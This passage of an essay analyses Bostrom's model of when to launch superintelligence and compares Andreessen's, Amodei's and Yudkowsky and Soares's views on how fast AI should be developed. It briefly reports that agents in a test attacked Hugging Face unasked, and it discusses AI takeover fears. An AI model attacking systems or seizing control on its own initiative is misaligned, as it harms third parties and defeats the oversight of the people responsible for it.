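IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* reports that Bostrom has since called an estimate of 1,200 to 1,400 years a "quite conservative lower bound" and that he offers no clinical evidence for it. The figure is an assumption about what superintelligence could do, so the 97% is only what would follow if the assumption were true.

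The general version also allows for how good the years are. Health economists measure this in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). They multiply each year by a weight for its quality, so that two years at a weight of 0.5 count as much as one year in full health. The standard gamble is one way to find the weights. Bostrom writes q0 for the quality of life before superintelligence and q1 for its quality afterwards, and m0 and m1 for the yearly risks of death. Someone with a constant yearly risk of death m lives 1/m more years on average, and these are worth q/m. Launching at once is therefore better than never launching when

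(1 − x) × q1/m1 > q0/m0,

which rearranges to

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

Suppose superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60. If quality of life stayed the same, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life afterwards were twice as good, the break-even risk would rise to 1 − 40/120, or 67%.

A person's opinion of present life enters the formula through q0. In the 60-year case, the break-even risk depends heavily on whether she thinks superintelligence would double the quality of life or leave it unchanged. In the 1,400-year case, doubling the quality of life raises the break-even risk only from 97.1% to 98.6%. If superintelligence could end ageing, people who love their lives and people who merely put up with them would reach almost the same answer, because nearly all of the gain would come from the extra years.

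The 97% figure also depends on the catastrophe being no worse than death. Bostrom also posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter argued that a badly controlled superintelligence might leave many people in inescapable servitude. If the catastrophe were 1,400 years of life as bad as the good outcome is good, C would be −1,400 and the break-even risk would fall to 49%.

### How long to wait

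Bostrom then lets safety research lower the risk before the launch, which brings in the same trade-off as the timing rule in the opening section. His equations reduce to a short rule, which is to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + k),

where k is the rate at which safety work reduces the remaining risk. (A fall of 10% a year corresponds to a k of 0.105.) The delays in the following table are Bostrom's, and the second column comes from the rule.

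| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter noticed the error, and the rule confirms the correction.

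The best wait is short when safety work is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest waits occur when safety work proceeds at an intermediate speed and the initial risk is high. If safety work makes no progress, launching is favoured at any risk below 97%, the same threshold as in the choice between now and never.

These waits are probably too short, because the model has too many people dying in the next few years. Bostrom sets m0, the constant annual risk of death, at 1/40, or 2.5%, to give a life expectancy of 40 years. That would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, more than three times the actual 62 million. The actual risk of death rises with age, so most people now alive will die decades from now. Using a more realistic 1% lowers the launch threshold from 19% to 8% when safety work cuts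 the risk of launching by a tenth each year. Someone who starts from a 20% risk would then wait more than eight years instead of eight months. Bostrom also uses 2.5% in his later models, so the delays below are probably too short as well.

### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom adds considerations one at a time. The next table shows one case, in which safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. Each row includes the additions from all the rows above it.

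| What counts | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| Later years count 3% less per year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| Life afterwards is twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| Extra years have diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

Discounting, which gives less weight to benefits the later they come, lengthens the wait in the second row. It removes much of the value of the extra centuries, which lie mostly in the distant future, but little of the value of the decades that a failed launch would destroy.

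A higher discount rate can instead shorten the wait if life after the launch is much better. Waiting then also postpones the better life, which matters more to an impatient person. When the risk starts at 50% and quality of life stays the same, raising the discount rate from low to medium to high lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 11.3 and then 12.5. When quality of life doubles, the same changes shorten it from 7.7 years to 6.7 and then 5.7. But even with doubled quality, higher discount rates still lengthen the wait if the risk starts at 80% and safety work lowers it by only 1% a year.

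The better life would be after the launch, the earlier the best launch date, but this effect has a limit. With a 3% discount rate and a 10% yearly fall in risk, Bostrom's equations give a launch threshold of 15% if life stays as good as it is now, 25% if it becomes twice as good, 32% if it becomes ten times as good and only 34% if it becomes infinitely better. The limit exists because a better future increases what people would lose from a failed launch as well as what they would lose by dying before a successful one. A very low opinion of present life can therefore justify a much earlier launch, but not launching immediately whatever the risk.

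The last row of the table allows for people caring less about each extra year as their lives get longer. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, even with $10,000 added to the prize. Jones applied diminishing returns only to consumption, while Bostrom tests the effect of applying them to years of life. The waits become longer, but the accepted risk stays high. Someone who faces a 50% risk at the start waits 8.4 years and then launches with a 20.6% chance of killing everyone.

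### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The analysis so far assumes that the risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom's most distinctive advice comes from dropping that assumption. He separates the years before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI) from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. He doesn't distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence. Before AGI exists, safety researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have it, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by slower gains as researchers use up the easiest ideas.

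In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After AGI arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the following year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. The risk therefore falls by nearly half in the first 16 months with the finished system, compared with less than a quarter in the five years before it arrives.

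If the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to pause for nine months after AGI arrives, so the launch comes almost six years from now. If people could have AGI immediately, it would be better to take it and pause for 1.3 years. This would raise the risk at launch from 9.4% to about 10.5%, but the benefits would come more than four years earlier. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning a quick approach to AGI followed by slow, careful deployment.

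The hurry in this plan depends on both how safety research works and how much people value their lives. If researchers could learn nearly as much from earlier systems, there would be less reason to rush towards AGI. Bostrom's rates of progress are illustrative, not measured. His model also places the danger from AI itself at the moment of launch, as though building AGI and keeping it in a laboratory were safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a formal model of how a laboratory should pace its work, also counts dangers during development. In that model, further development can make safety research more productive but leaves the earlier stages unprotected. Whether it is better to hurry depends on which effect is larger.

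Bostrom separately calculates how other dangers and medical progress would affect the best length of pause. If AI that falls just short of AGI doubles the death rate, for instance by spreading bioweapons, the best pause is shorter. If medicine sharply reduces deaths without AGI, the best pause is longer. In the scenario above with a starting risk of 50%, cutting the death rate to its post-AGI level when AGI arrives extends the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

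A commenter on LessWrong objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medical progress is, although it could change his conclusion. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity would be a good reason to wait longer, but that it had been slow. He added that AI short of AGI might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause late instead of early. He still gave no probability. Someone who expects an effective treatment for ageing within 20 years should prefer a later launch than Bostrom recommends in his main tables.

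In practice, nobody would know the risk exactly. In another version, researchers test the system each time they reduce its risk by a fifth, then launch or wait depending on the results. In the same five-year scenario, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In some other scenarios it shortens the pause, because good results make people confident enough to launch. The benefit depends on decision-makers being willing to act on bad results.

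### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists many ways that trying to impose a pause could do harm. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to secret programmes, to the military or to less careful countries. Governments might build an oppressive system of control to enforce the pause, and a temporary ban might become permanent. A hardware overhang and better algorithms could also build up during the pause, which could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended.

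One commenter replied that most of these describe pauses that failed. In the commenter's view, a successful pause would also stop progress on chips and algorithms, and would end only when there was wide agreement that it was safe to continue. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks pausing is bad in itself. But people deciding whether to campaign for a pause have to consider how likely it is to fail, and neither Bostrom nor the commenter estimates this.

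Bostrom's preferred kind of pause has practical problems too. The leading developer would use some or all of its lead for extra safety work, which would require no new regulator and would end when a rival caught up. Yet he says that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months, while many of his models call for a pause of more than a year. If the leader had only three months, hurrying to AGI would bring the danger forward without leaving enough time for the safety work meant to justify the hurry. Bostrom mentions that America and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period. Without such an agreement, society could easily follow his advice to reach AGI quickly but not his advice to then slow down.

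### Who gains from an early launch

The best launch date for each person depends on their chance of dying, so it can differ from the best date for the average person. Under the rule above, if safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by a tenth each year, someone very old, with a 10% annual chance of dying, would want to launch once that risk had fallen to 48%. Someone in early middle age, with a 0.2% annual chance of dying, would want to wait until it had fallen to about 1%. They would want different dates even if they agreed on every fact about AI and cared equally about staying alive.

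Bostrom also expects poor and unhappy people to favour an earlier launch than comfortable people do, because they have less to lose and more to gain from a better life. He argues that people in poor countries have less time to wait, because their shorter lifespans leave them with fewer remaining years even though they are younger on average.

Prioritarianism strengthens the case for speed. On this view, a benefit of a given size counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. This differs from diminishing returns, which is why a hundred dollars usually helps a poor person more than a rich one. A prioritarian would favour the poor person even if the money would help both equally, for instance because the rich person had run out of cash and needed a taxi. If old, sick and poor people are worse off and also want an earlier launch, giving their interests extra weight makes the best date earlier.

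As with the growth in Jones's model, this depends on the benefits reaching the worst off. Suppose only a tenth of the world's people received the treatment and lived 1,400 years, while everyone else kept their 40 years. The average would be 176 years and the break-even risk would still be 77%. But nine people in ten would gain no years and face a large risk of losing those they had. Bostrom sets aside most questions about who would receive the benefits.

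A prioritarian's view on timing also depends on how they decide who is worse off. Counting people with few years left as worse off gives extra weight to the old, while counting people who have had few years so far gives it to the young, which favours waiting. Bostrom uses an example to reject measuring by years lived so far. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim merely from having lived less. He thinks it makes more sense to look at total lifespan, which is the same for both.

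### The full cup

Some people think a life can be complete. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living far beyond that age adds little. An early launch then looks much less attractive, because success would offer fewer valuable extra years and failure would deprive the young of the full life that the old have already had.

The effect on the break-even risk is large. Take a 20-year-old who can expect to live 45 of the 50 years before her seventieth birthday. If years after 70 count for nothing and her quality of life stays the same, superintelligence can give her at most five more valuable years. Her break-even risk is then 5/50, or 10%, rather than the original 97%. A 75-year-old with the same view would have no valuable years left to gain or lose.

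Bostrom argues that people who find this view attractive confuse old age with the things that now come with it, such as illness, loneliness and the loss of friends. These are reasons not to want many more years as an old person today, but they would not apply to someone healthy and surrounded by friends in a flourishing world. He sees no reason why such a person's life should lose its value at 70.

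He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. Researchers asked the patients how much of a remaining year of life they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health, and more than two thirds would give up a month at most. Those still alive a year later would give up even less. This is good evidence against assuming that old people have had enough of life, but it concerns only one more year, and someone could want that year and still see little point in another thousand.

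The same study weakens another part of Bostrom's argument. A patient who would give up at most one month in twelve for excellent health considers a year in her present condition worth at least 11/12 of a year in excellent health. She therefore has almost as much to lose as a healthy person with the same time left. Her reason to want an early launch is that she may die soon, rather than that her quality of life is poor. Even the patients' representatives underestimated how much the patients wanted to live.

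### What people want besides a long life

Other commenters on LessWrong say Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom combines a person-affecting view with a very narrow idea of what is good for people. People want things that QALYs do not measure. They want their children to be happy and the world to go on after them, and some want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom had considered concern for family in the paper. He expects its effects to roughly cancel out, because grandparents may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. On understanding the world, he replied that AI could explain things better and perhaps improve our minds, and that most people already use devices they don't understand. This reply does more for someone who wants explanations than for someone who wants human beings to keep running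 the world, because a person can fully understand a decision and still have no say in it.

Bostrom granted that people want the world not to end, but said that this belongs in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk. It also belongs in his own analysis, because if a living person cares about what happens after her death, human extinction would frustrate her wishes, even on a person-affecting view. Haggstrom, who cares about future generations, similarly complains that Bostrom's discussion of caring for others covers only people alive today.

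One commenter reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. When the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people who consider only themselves would wait eight months and have a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Those willing to give up 10% would wait 11 years and have a life expectancy of 1,008 years. Waiting 11 years instead of eight months cuts the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. A mild concern for humanity's future therefore delays the best launch date by about a decade.

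Other critics reject the person-affecting view itself. A familiar objection is the non-identity problem. Our choices affect who will be born, and the narrowest versions of the view permit creating a person with a barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful one. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* notes that philosophers long considered this the most serious objection, but that a growing number now accept that the choice is permissible. It adds that others have built wider versions of the view that avoid this conclusion.

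Another commenter asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned in this way. Under the simple model, people with 40 years left should have accepted a 97% risk of extinction for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years. If several generations in a row had taken gambles like that, humanity would almost certainly have died out long ago, even though each generation was acting in its own interest. The calculation could still be right for people alive today, but nobody who cares about what comes after them would want everyone to adopt it as a rule.

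### Killing 97 people to save three

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A commenter pointed out that under the simple model, as for Jones's planner, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous. But the commenter argued that the first is even worse for someone who cares even a little about future generations, because the survivors of the second could rebuild.

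Bostrom answered that he had not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and he built the later models because the simple one leaves out so much. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. And some people care about inequality of outcomes, which is far greater when a few live for centuries and the rest die.

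The commenter pointed out that the later models have the same difficulty, though with smaller numbers. In the basic timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%. A plan to kill 32% of people so that the others could live longer would also horrify most people.

Bostrom is right that the two plans differ in more than their totals. But the lottery is wrong in large part because someone decides to kill people who never agreed to it. A developer who launched superintelligence with a 32% chance of killing everyone would not intend their deaths, but would impose the risk on them just as surely. The comparison is therefore most troubling when people have had no say in the launch.

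### Who may decide on the operation

Haggstrom thinks the developers of superintelligence need something like the consent a surgeon needs from a patient. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree may be too much, since it would amount to a ban. He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's people, and finds it shocking that Bostrom never mentions consent.

When Kulveit raised the same point about the surgery comparison, Bostrom replied that analysing a patient's options can help the patient choose without taking the choice away. Likewise, people can study how the timing of AI would affect different interests, regardless of who should decide. That is true, but nobody can opt out of a launch the way a patient can refuse surgery.

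A majority vote would make a launch more legitimate, but it would not show that any delay beforehand had been fair to the people who died in that time. Most people are young enough to benefit from waiting, so a majority could choose a delay that many old and sick people would not survive.

Haggstrom also doubts that people want what Bostrom's models assume. He expects that the average person, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He offers no survey to support this. People might also refuse because they don't believe anyone could live that long, in which case their refusal would be weak evidence of how much they want to. Still, he has a point about paternalism, because someone who overrides people's refusal on the grounds that the model shows they would live longer is deciding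 for them how much a longer life is worth.

### One part of a fuller view

Haggstrom calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the conclusions whenever anyone finds them reckless. Bostrom told his critics on LessWrong that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so it is useful to work out what it implies. He had done the same for the impersonal view in earlier papers. He also warns in the new paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

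That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but several readers complained that the paper is less careful elsewhere. Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating that this holds only for existing people. In the PDF, he writes that it becomes "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but the forum copy has only "plausible".

Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as general support for acceleration, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. By May, the Brazilian magazine Exame had told its readers that the paper's logic would mathematically justify even a 96% chance of destroying humanity. *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026), the Exame article, also explains that Bostrom does not recommend launching immediately and that he considers only people alive today. The paper's 97% figure comes from the version of his model with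 no waiting, no diminishing returns and no concern for anyone not yet born.

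## The same hopes, three speeds: Andreessen, Amodei, and Yudkowsky and Soares

Bostrom counts the deaths of people waiting for superintelligence as a harm of delay. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made the same argument, less carefully, in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder", as Fortune (2023) reported.

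Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also expects AI to save a great many lives, but in September 2026 he called for slower progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dream of a wonderful future with superintelligence but want a worldwide halt. Catastrophe here means extinction, though Amodei also worries about people losing control of AI and about smaller disasters.

### Delay as murder

Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies. According to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*, he thinks that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire and that the human population could grow to 50 billion. The firm still promotes these ideas. In January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a 2023 podcast in which its two founders discuss them.

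The manifesto is close in spirit to effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a loose online movement that wants people to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible. Some members would also welcome AIs as humanity's successors, but Andreessen's argument about saving lives doesn't depend on that view.

His charge of murder depends on three other claims: that AI would save these people soon, that nothing else would, and that failing to save someone is as bad as killing them.

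AI probably won't make cures for most diseases available soon. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulator. Even if an AI found a cure tomorrow, many of the people who need it now would die before they could have it. A year's delay would still mean that another year's worth of patients die without the cure. But those patients would die most of a decade from now, which gives other researchers time to save some of them.

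Less advanced AI might also help. For example, a computer could prevent car crashes by driving safely without being able to do anything else, so a limit on the most powerful general systems could leave it unaffected. Fortune (2023), in a second article on the manifesto, asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. 404 Media accused Andreessen of attacking a strawman, arguing that most people like technology and object only to particular uses.

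The comparison with killing is harder to assess. Most people think drowning a child is worse than failing to rescue one. But someone who campaigns for a pause is closer to a person who holds back a lifeguard, and that is much worse than not swimming out oneself. In that respect, Andreessen's charge is fairer than it first looks. However, if she holds the lifeguard back because his boat might run over everyone else in the water, she isn't a murderer, even if the swimmer drowns.

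If every preventable death were murder, the charge would also reach much further than Andreessen intends. A rich investor who could pay for malaria nets but spends the money on something else would be a murderer too. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* points out that he applies the standard in only one direction, calling deaths that AI could have prevented murder but not deaths from a lack of oversight. Anyone who thinks letting people die is as bad as killing them has to count both kinds of death.

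### Counting the deaths

Suppose AI would end all deaths, including those from accidents and old age, on the day it arrived. On the figures in the opening section, 62 million people would then die during a year's delay, and the delay would need to lower the extinction risk by about 0.75 percentage points to make up for those deaths. A delay that cut the risk from 10% to 9% would save 82 million of the world's 8.2 billion people on average, though it would save nobody during the year itself.

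The table gives the fall in extinction risk, in percentage points, that would make up for delays of different lengths at today's death rate.

| Length of delay | AI would have ended all deaths | AI would have prevented half | AI would have prevented a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 2 years | 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 10 years | 7.6 | 3.8 | 0.76 |
| 50 years | 38 | 19 | 3.8 |

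Counting deaths gives every death equal weight, which is reasonable if AI would let everyone live for centuries. If it would only cure diseases, many of the people it saved would be old and might gain ten years each, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. A year's delay would then lose 620 million years of life, and each percentage point of extinction risk would lose an expected 3.3 billion. The delay would be justified if it reduced the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points.

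Andreessen attacks the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology until there is good evidence that it is safe. AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects extracts from writing on AI, quotes him as saying that the principle's inventors wanted to stop civilian nuclear power. But the deaths calculation involves no special caution, because it gives a death from AI the same weight as a death from cancer.

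On these numbers, Andreessen can reject a year's delay only if he believes that the risk is tiny or that waiting would barely reduce it. If the whole risk is below 0.75%, no delay can lower it by 0.75 percentage points, so he is right to hurry in the extreme case where AI immediately ends all deaths. This is a belief about AI, and someone could care just as much about the dying without sharing it. Someone who hopes for 50 billion people also has more to lose from extinction than someone who counts only those alive now.

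The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also calls himself a techno-optimist. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, he argues that optimism means working for a good future instead of declaring one inevitable.

As in Jones's model, much also depends on who receives the gains. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces. Even if that is true of past inventions, it may not be true of AI, which Amodei fears could concentrate wealth.

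### What Amodei hopes to cure

Amodei began his career as a biologist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. He has as much reason as Andreessen to count the deaths a delay would cause.

Amodei's most detailed account of the benefits is the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He predicts that it would give biology 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

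Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that talent matters more than luck. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doubts that they could make them a hundred times as fast, because cells take time to grow and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

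Amodei thinks clinical trials would slow AI-driven medical progress less than people expect. Trials take so long partly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the Covid vaccines in nine months because the vaccines worked very well.

Amodei expects all this to defeat most diseases and to cure or prevent most mental illness. In a passage reproduced in AI for Less Suffering, he also suggests that life expectancy, which nearly doubled in the 20th century, could double again to 150. He is less confident about poverty, because intelligence alone may not fix the corruption and weak institutions that hold poor countries back. Income per head is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. If AI enriched the United States and did little for sub-Saharan Africa, he would consider it a terrible moral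 failure.

Amodei admits that these are guesses. Even if they are right, they weaken Andreessen's claim that nothing else would save people, because Amodei expects AI to speed up work that human biologists would otherwise finish unaided in 50 to 100 years. Faster cures would be worth a great deal, since about three billion people die in 50 years, but their value depends on how many people survive to receive them.

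### What he fears, and the slowdown he asks for

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei asks what a national security adviser would fear if 50 million geniuses suddenly appeared. They might have goals of their own and take over. Terrorists might use them to kill on a huge scale, or a dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Even peaceful geniuses could put most people out of work, and the speed of change could destabilise societies in unforeseen ways.

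Amodei rejected the view that an AI takeover is inevitable, or that anyone can show from first principles that it is even probable. He thought "our odds are good" if people acted carefully. He wanted governments to intervene only as much as necessary, because rules can backfire and some people who doubt the danger may be right. He also thought democracies must stay ahead of autocracies, so, as Semafor summarised it, they had to move both fast and carefully.

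By June he wanted binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he proposed requiring outside testing of the most powerful models and letting the government block dangerous ones. He also asked drug regulators to move faster, for example by accepting computer simulations in place of some animal tests once the simulations work. He wanted faster medicine because of his concern for the sick, while asking for more caution about AI.

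In the September essay, Amodei goes further and asks companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. His second is that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

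His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety work. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

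Amodei doesn't want anyone to stop training models, and he expects progress to keep feeling fast. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants to keep advanced chips out of China so that it doesn't overtake America during a slowdown.

### Did his values change, or his beliefs?

Amodei's hopes are the same in September 2026 as in 2024. He still thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. The clearest change is in his view of how much a delay would achieve.

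He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models were so weak that studying their dangers was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom recommends a late pause for much the same reason.

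In the timing rule from the opening section, this is a change in how far p falls over the year. Amodei gives no figures, but suppose a year's pause would have cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points in 2023 and by 2 points in 2026. Someone who thought a year of lost cures was as bad as 0.75 points of extinction risk would oppose the first pause and support the second, while caring just as much about people who are ill.

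Amodei had also said in advance what would change his mind. In January he wrote that much stronger action might become necessary, but only with stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger. In September he pointed to an actual attack. He was following his own rule, though a reader may think that he should have acted sooner or that one incident proves little.

His critics suspect that money is a third explanation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that the investor Michael Burry called the proposal self-serving because it would protect the leaders from competitors who were catching up. Amodei himself says that a coordinated slowdown would let companies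 do safety work without giving up commercial advantage, so his request isn't strong evidence of how much he would sacrifice for safety.

But a self-interested person can still be right about the risk. Amodei himself had written in January, as Quartz noted, that the trillions of dollars at stake were a trap. Karpf concludes that the industry shouldn't set its own pace, which could be true whatever the best pace is.

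### Too slow for some, too fast for others

Huang and Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind all said they agreed that a slower pace was needed. One of them, Elon Musk, had said in July that a halt was neither practical nor desirable. Musk's two statements are compatible, since Amodei wasn't asking for a halt.

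David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, replied that if the companies thought superintelligence was dangerous, the easiest solution was to agree not to build it, which they could do without any new law. This is a fair challenge to a company that could slow down alone, although if it stopped, its rivals could continue without it. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported outside auditors but also wanted AI's benefits to spread faster to more countries and companies.

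Trump rejected the slowdown because he didn't want America to lose its lead over China. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Both objections concern who gets powerful AI first, and neither requires a view about whether the present world is good or bad.

Some accelerationists were more sympathetic. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) sums up his position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Someone who wants the benefits of AI as soon as possible might favour slowing down now if a serious accident would otherwise set AI back for many years.

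In November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Like Nielsen, he argues that the risk depends on people's choices, and he adds that the right choices can make it very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The rest of Amodei's case depends on this assumption. If careful work can make the risk very small within a year or two, a short delay is enough. If it can't, his own reasons for slowing down support a much longer one.

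Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it can't. He writes for the AI Futures Project, which has been studying how to slow AI down, and expects that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the companies to pause research as soon as possible while America tries hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would want America to resume as slowly as it could without losing.

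The sequel also describes a step Anthropic would take by itself. For 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls this a small first step and an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who had also criticised Bostrom's paper, found the offer hopelessly inadequate. He compares the companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who in his view needs to stop. He had first thought that Amodei wanted to slow down to 50, but now thought it was more like 85.

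Häggström supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might lead to a dangerous level of capability. A 14-day wait for each would delay progress by at most 84 days, less than a quarter of the shortest delay that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

### A halt by people who want the benefits

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. Yudkowsky spent several years trying to bring AI about as quickly as possible, until he realised that making it safe was a separate and difficult problem. He and Soares want people to halt work on superintelligence and take the time to "do the job properly".

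Yudkowsky and Soares accept that delaying a safe superintelligence would lead to deaths it could have prevented. But they think a superintelligence built now would kill everyone, including the sick people it was supposed to save, so delaying it would cause no extra deaths.

That point corrects the deaths calculation, which assumed that a launch would save everyone who would otherwise have died during the wait. If the launch fails, they die too. If the risk after a year's delay would still be p, the delay must lower the risk by about 0.75 × (1 − p) percentage points to be justified. That is 0.38 points if p is 50%, but only 0.04 if p is 95%.

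A long halt has to cut the risk by much more. According to the table, a 50-year halt would need to cut it by about 38 percentage points if AI would otherwise have ended all dying. Someone who thinks that building superintelligence now means near-certain death, and that 50 years would be enough to solve the problem, would expect the halt to cut the risk by far more than that. Someone who puts the risk at 20% could not support the halt on these numbers, because a 20% risk can't be cut by 38 points. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of deaths, the halt would need to cut the risk by only 3.8 points, and the same person could support it.

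To reduce what people would lose in the meantime, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest ordinary medical research, AI built for narrow purposes, and brain preservation.

Ordinary research is the safest of these, and they mention gene therapy and cancer vaccines as promising examples, but it is slow. Amodei writes that the average cancer drug adds only a few months of life, and treatments for ageing are especially slow to test because ageing takes decades. If he is right that human biologists need 50 to 100 years to do what AI could do in 5 to 10, most middle-aged people today will die before the cures arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that most of those people's grandchildren would live to see the cures, an outcome the two don't expect after a reckless launch.

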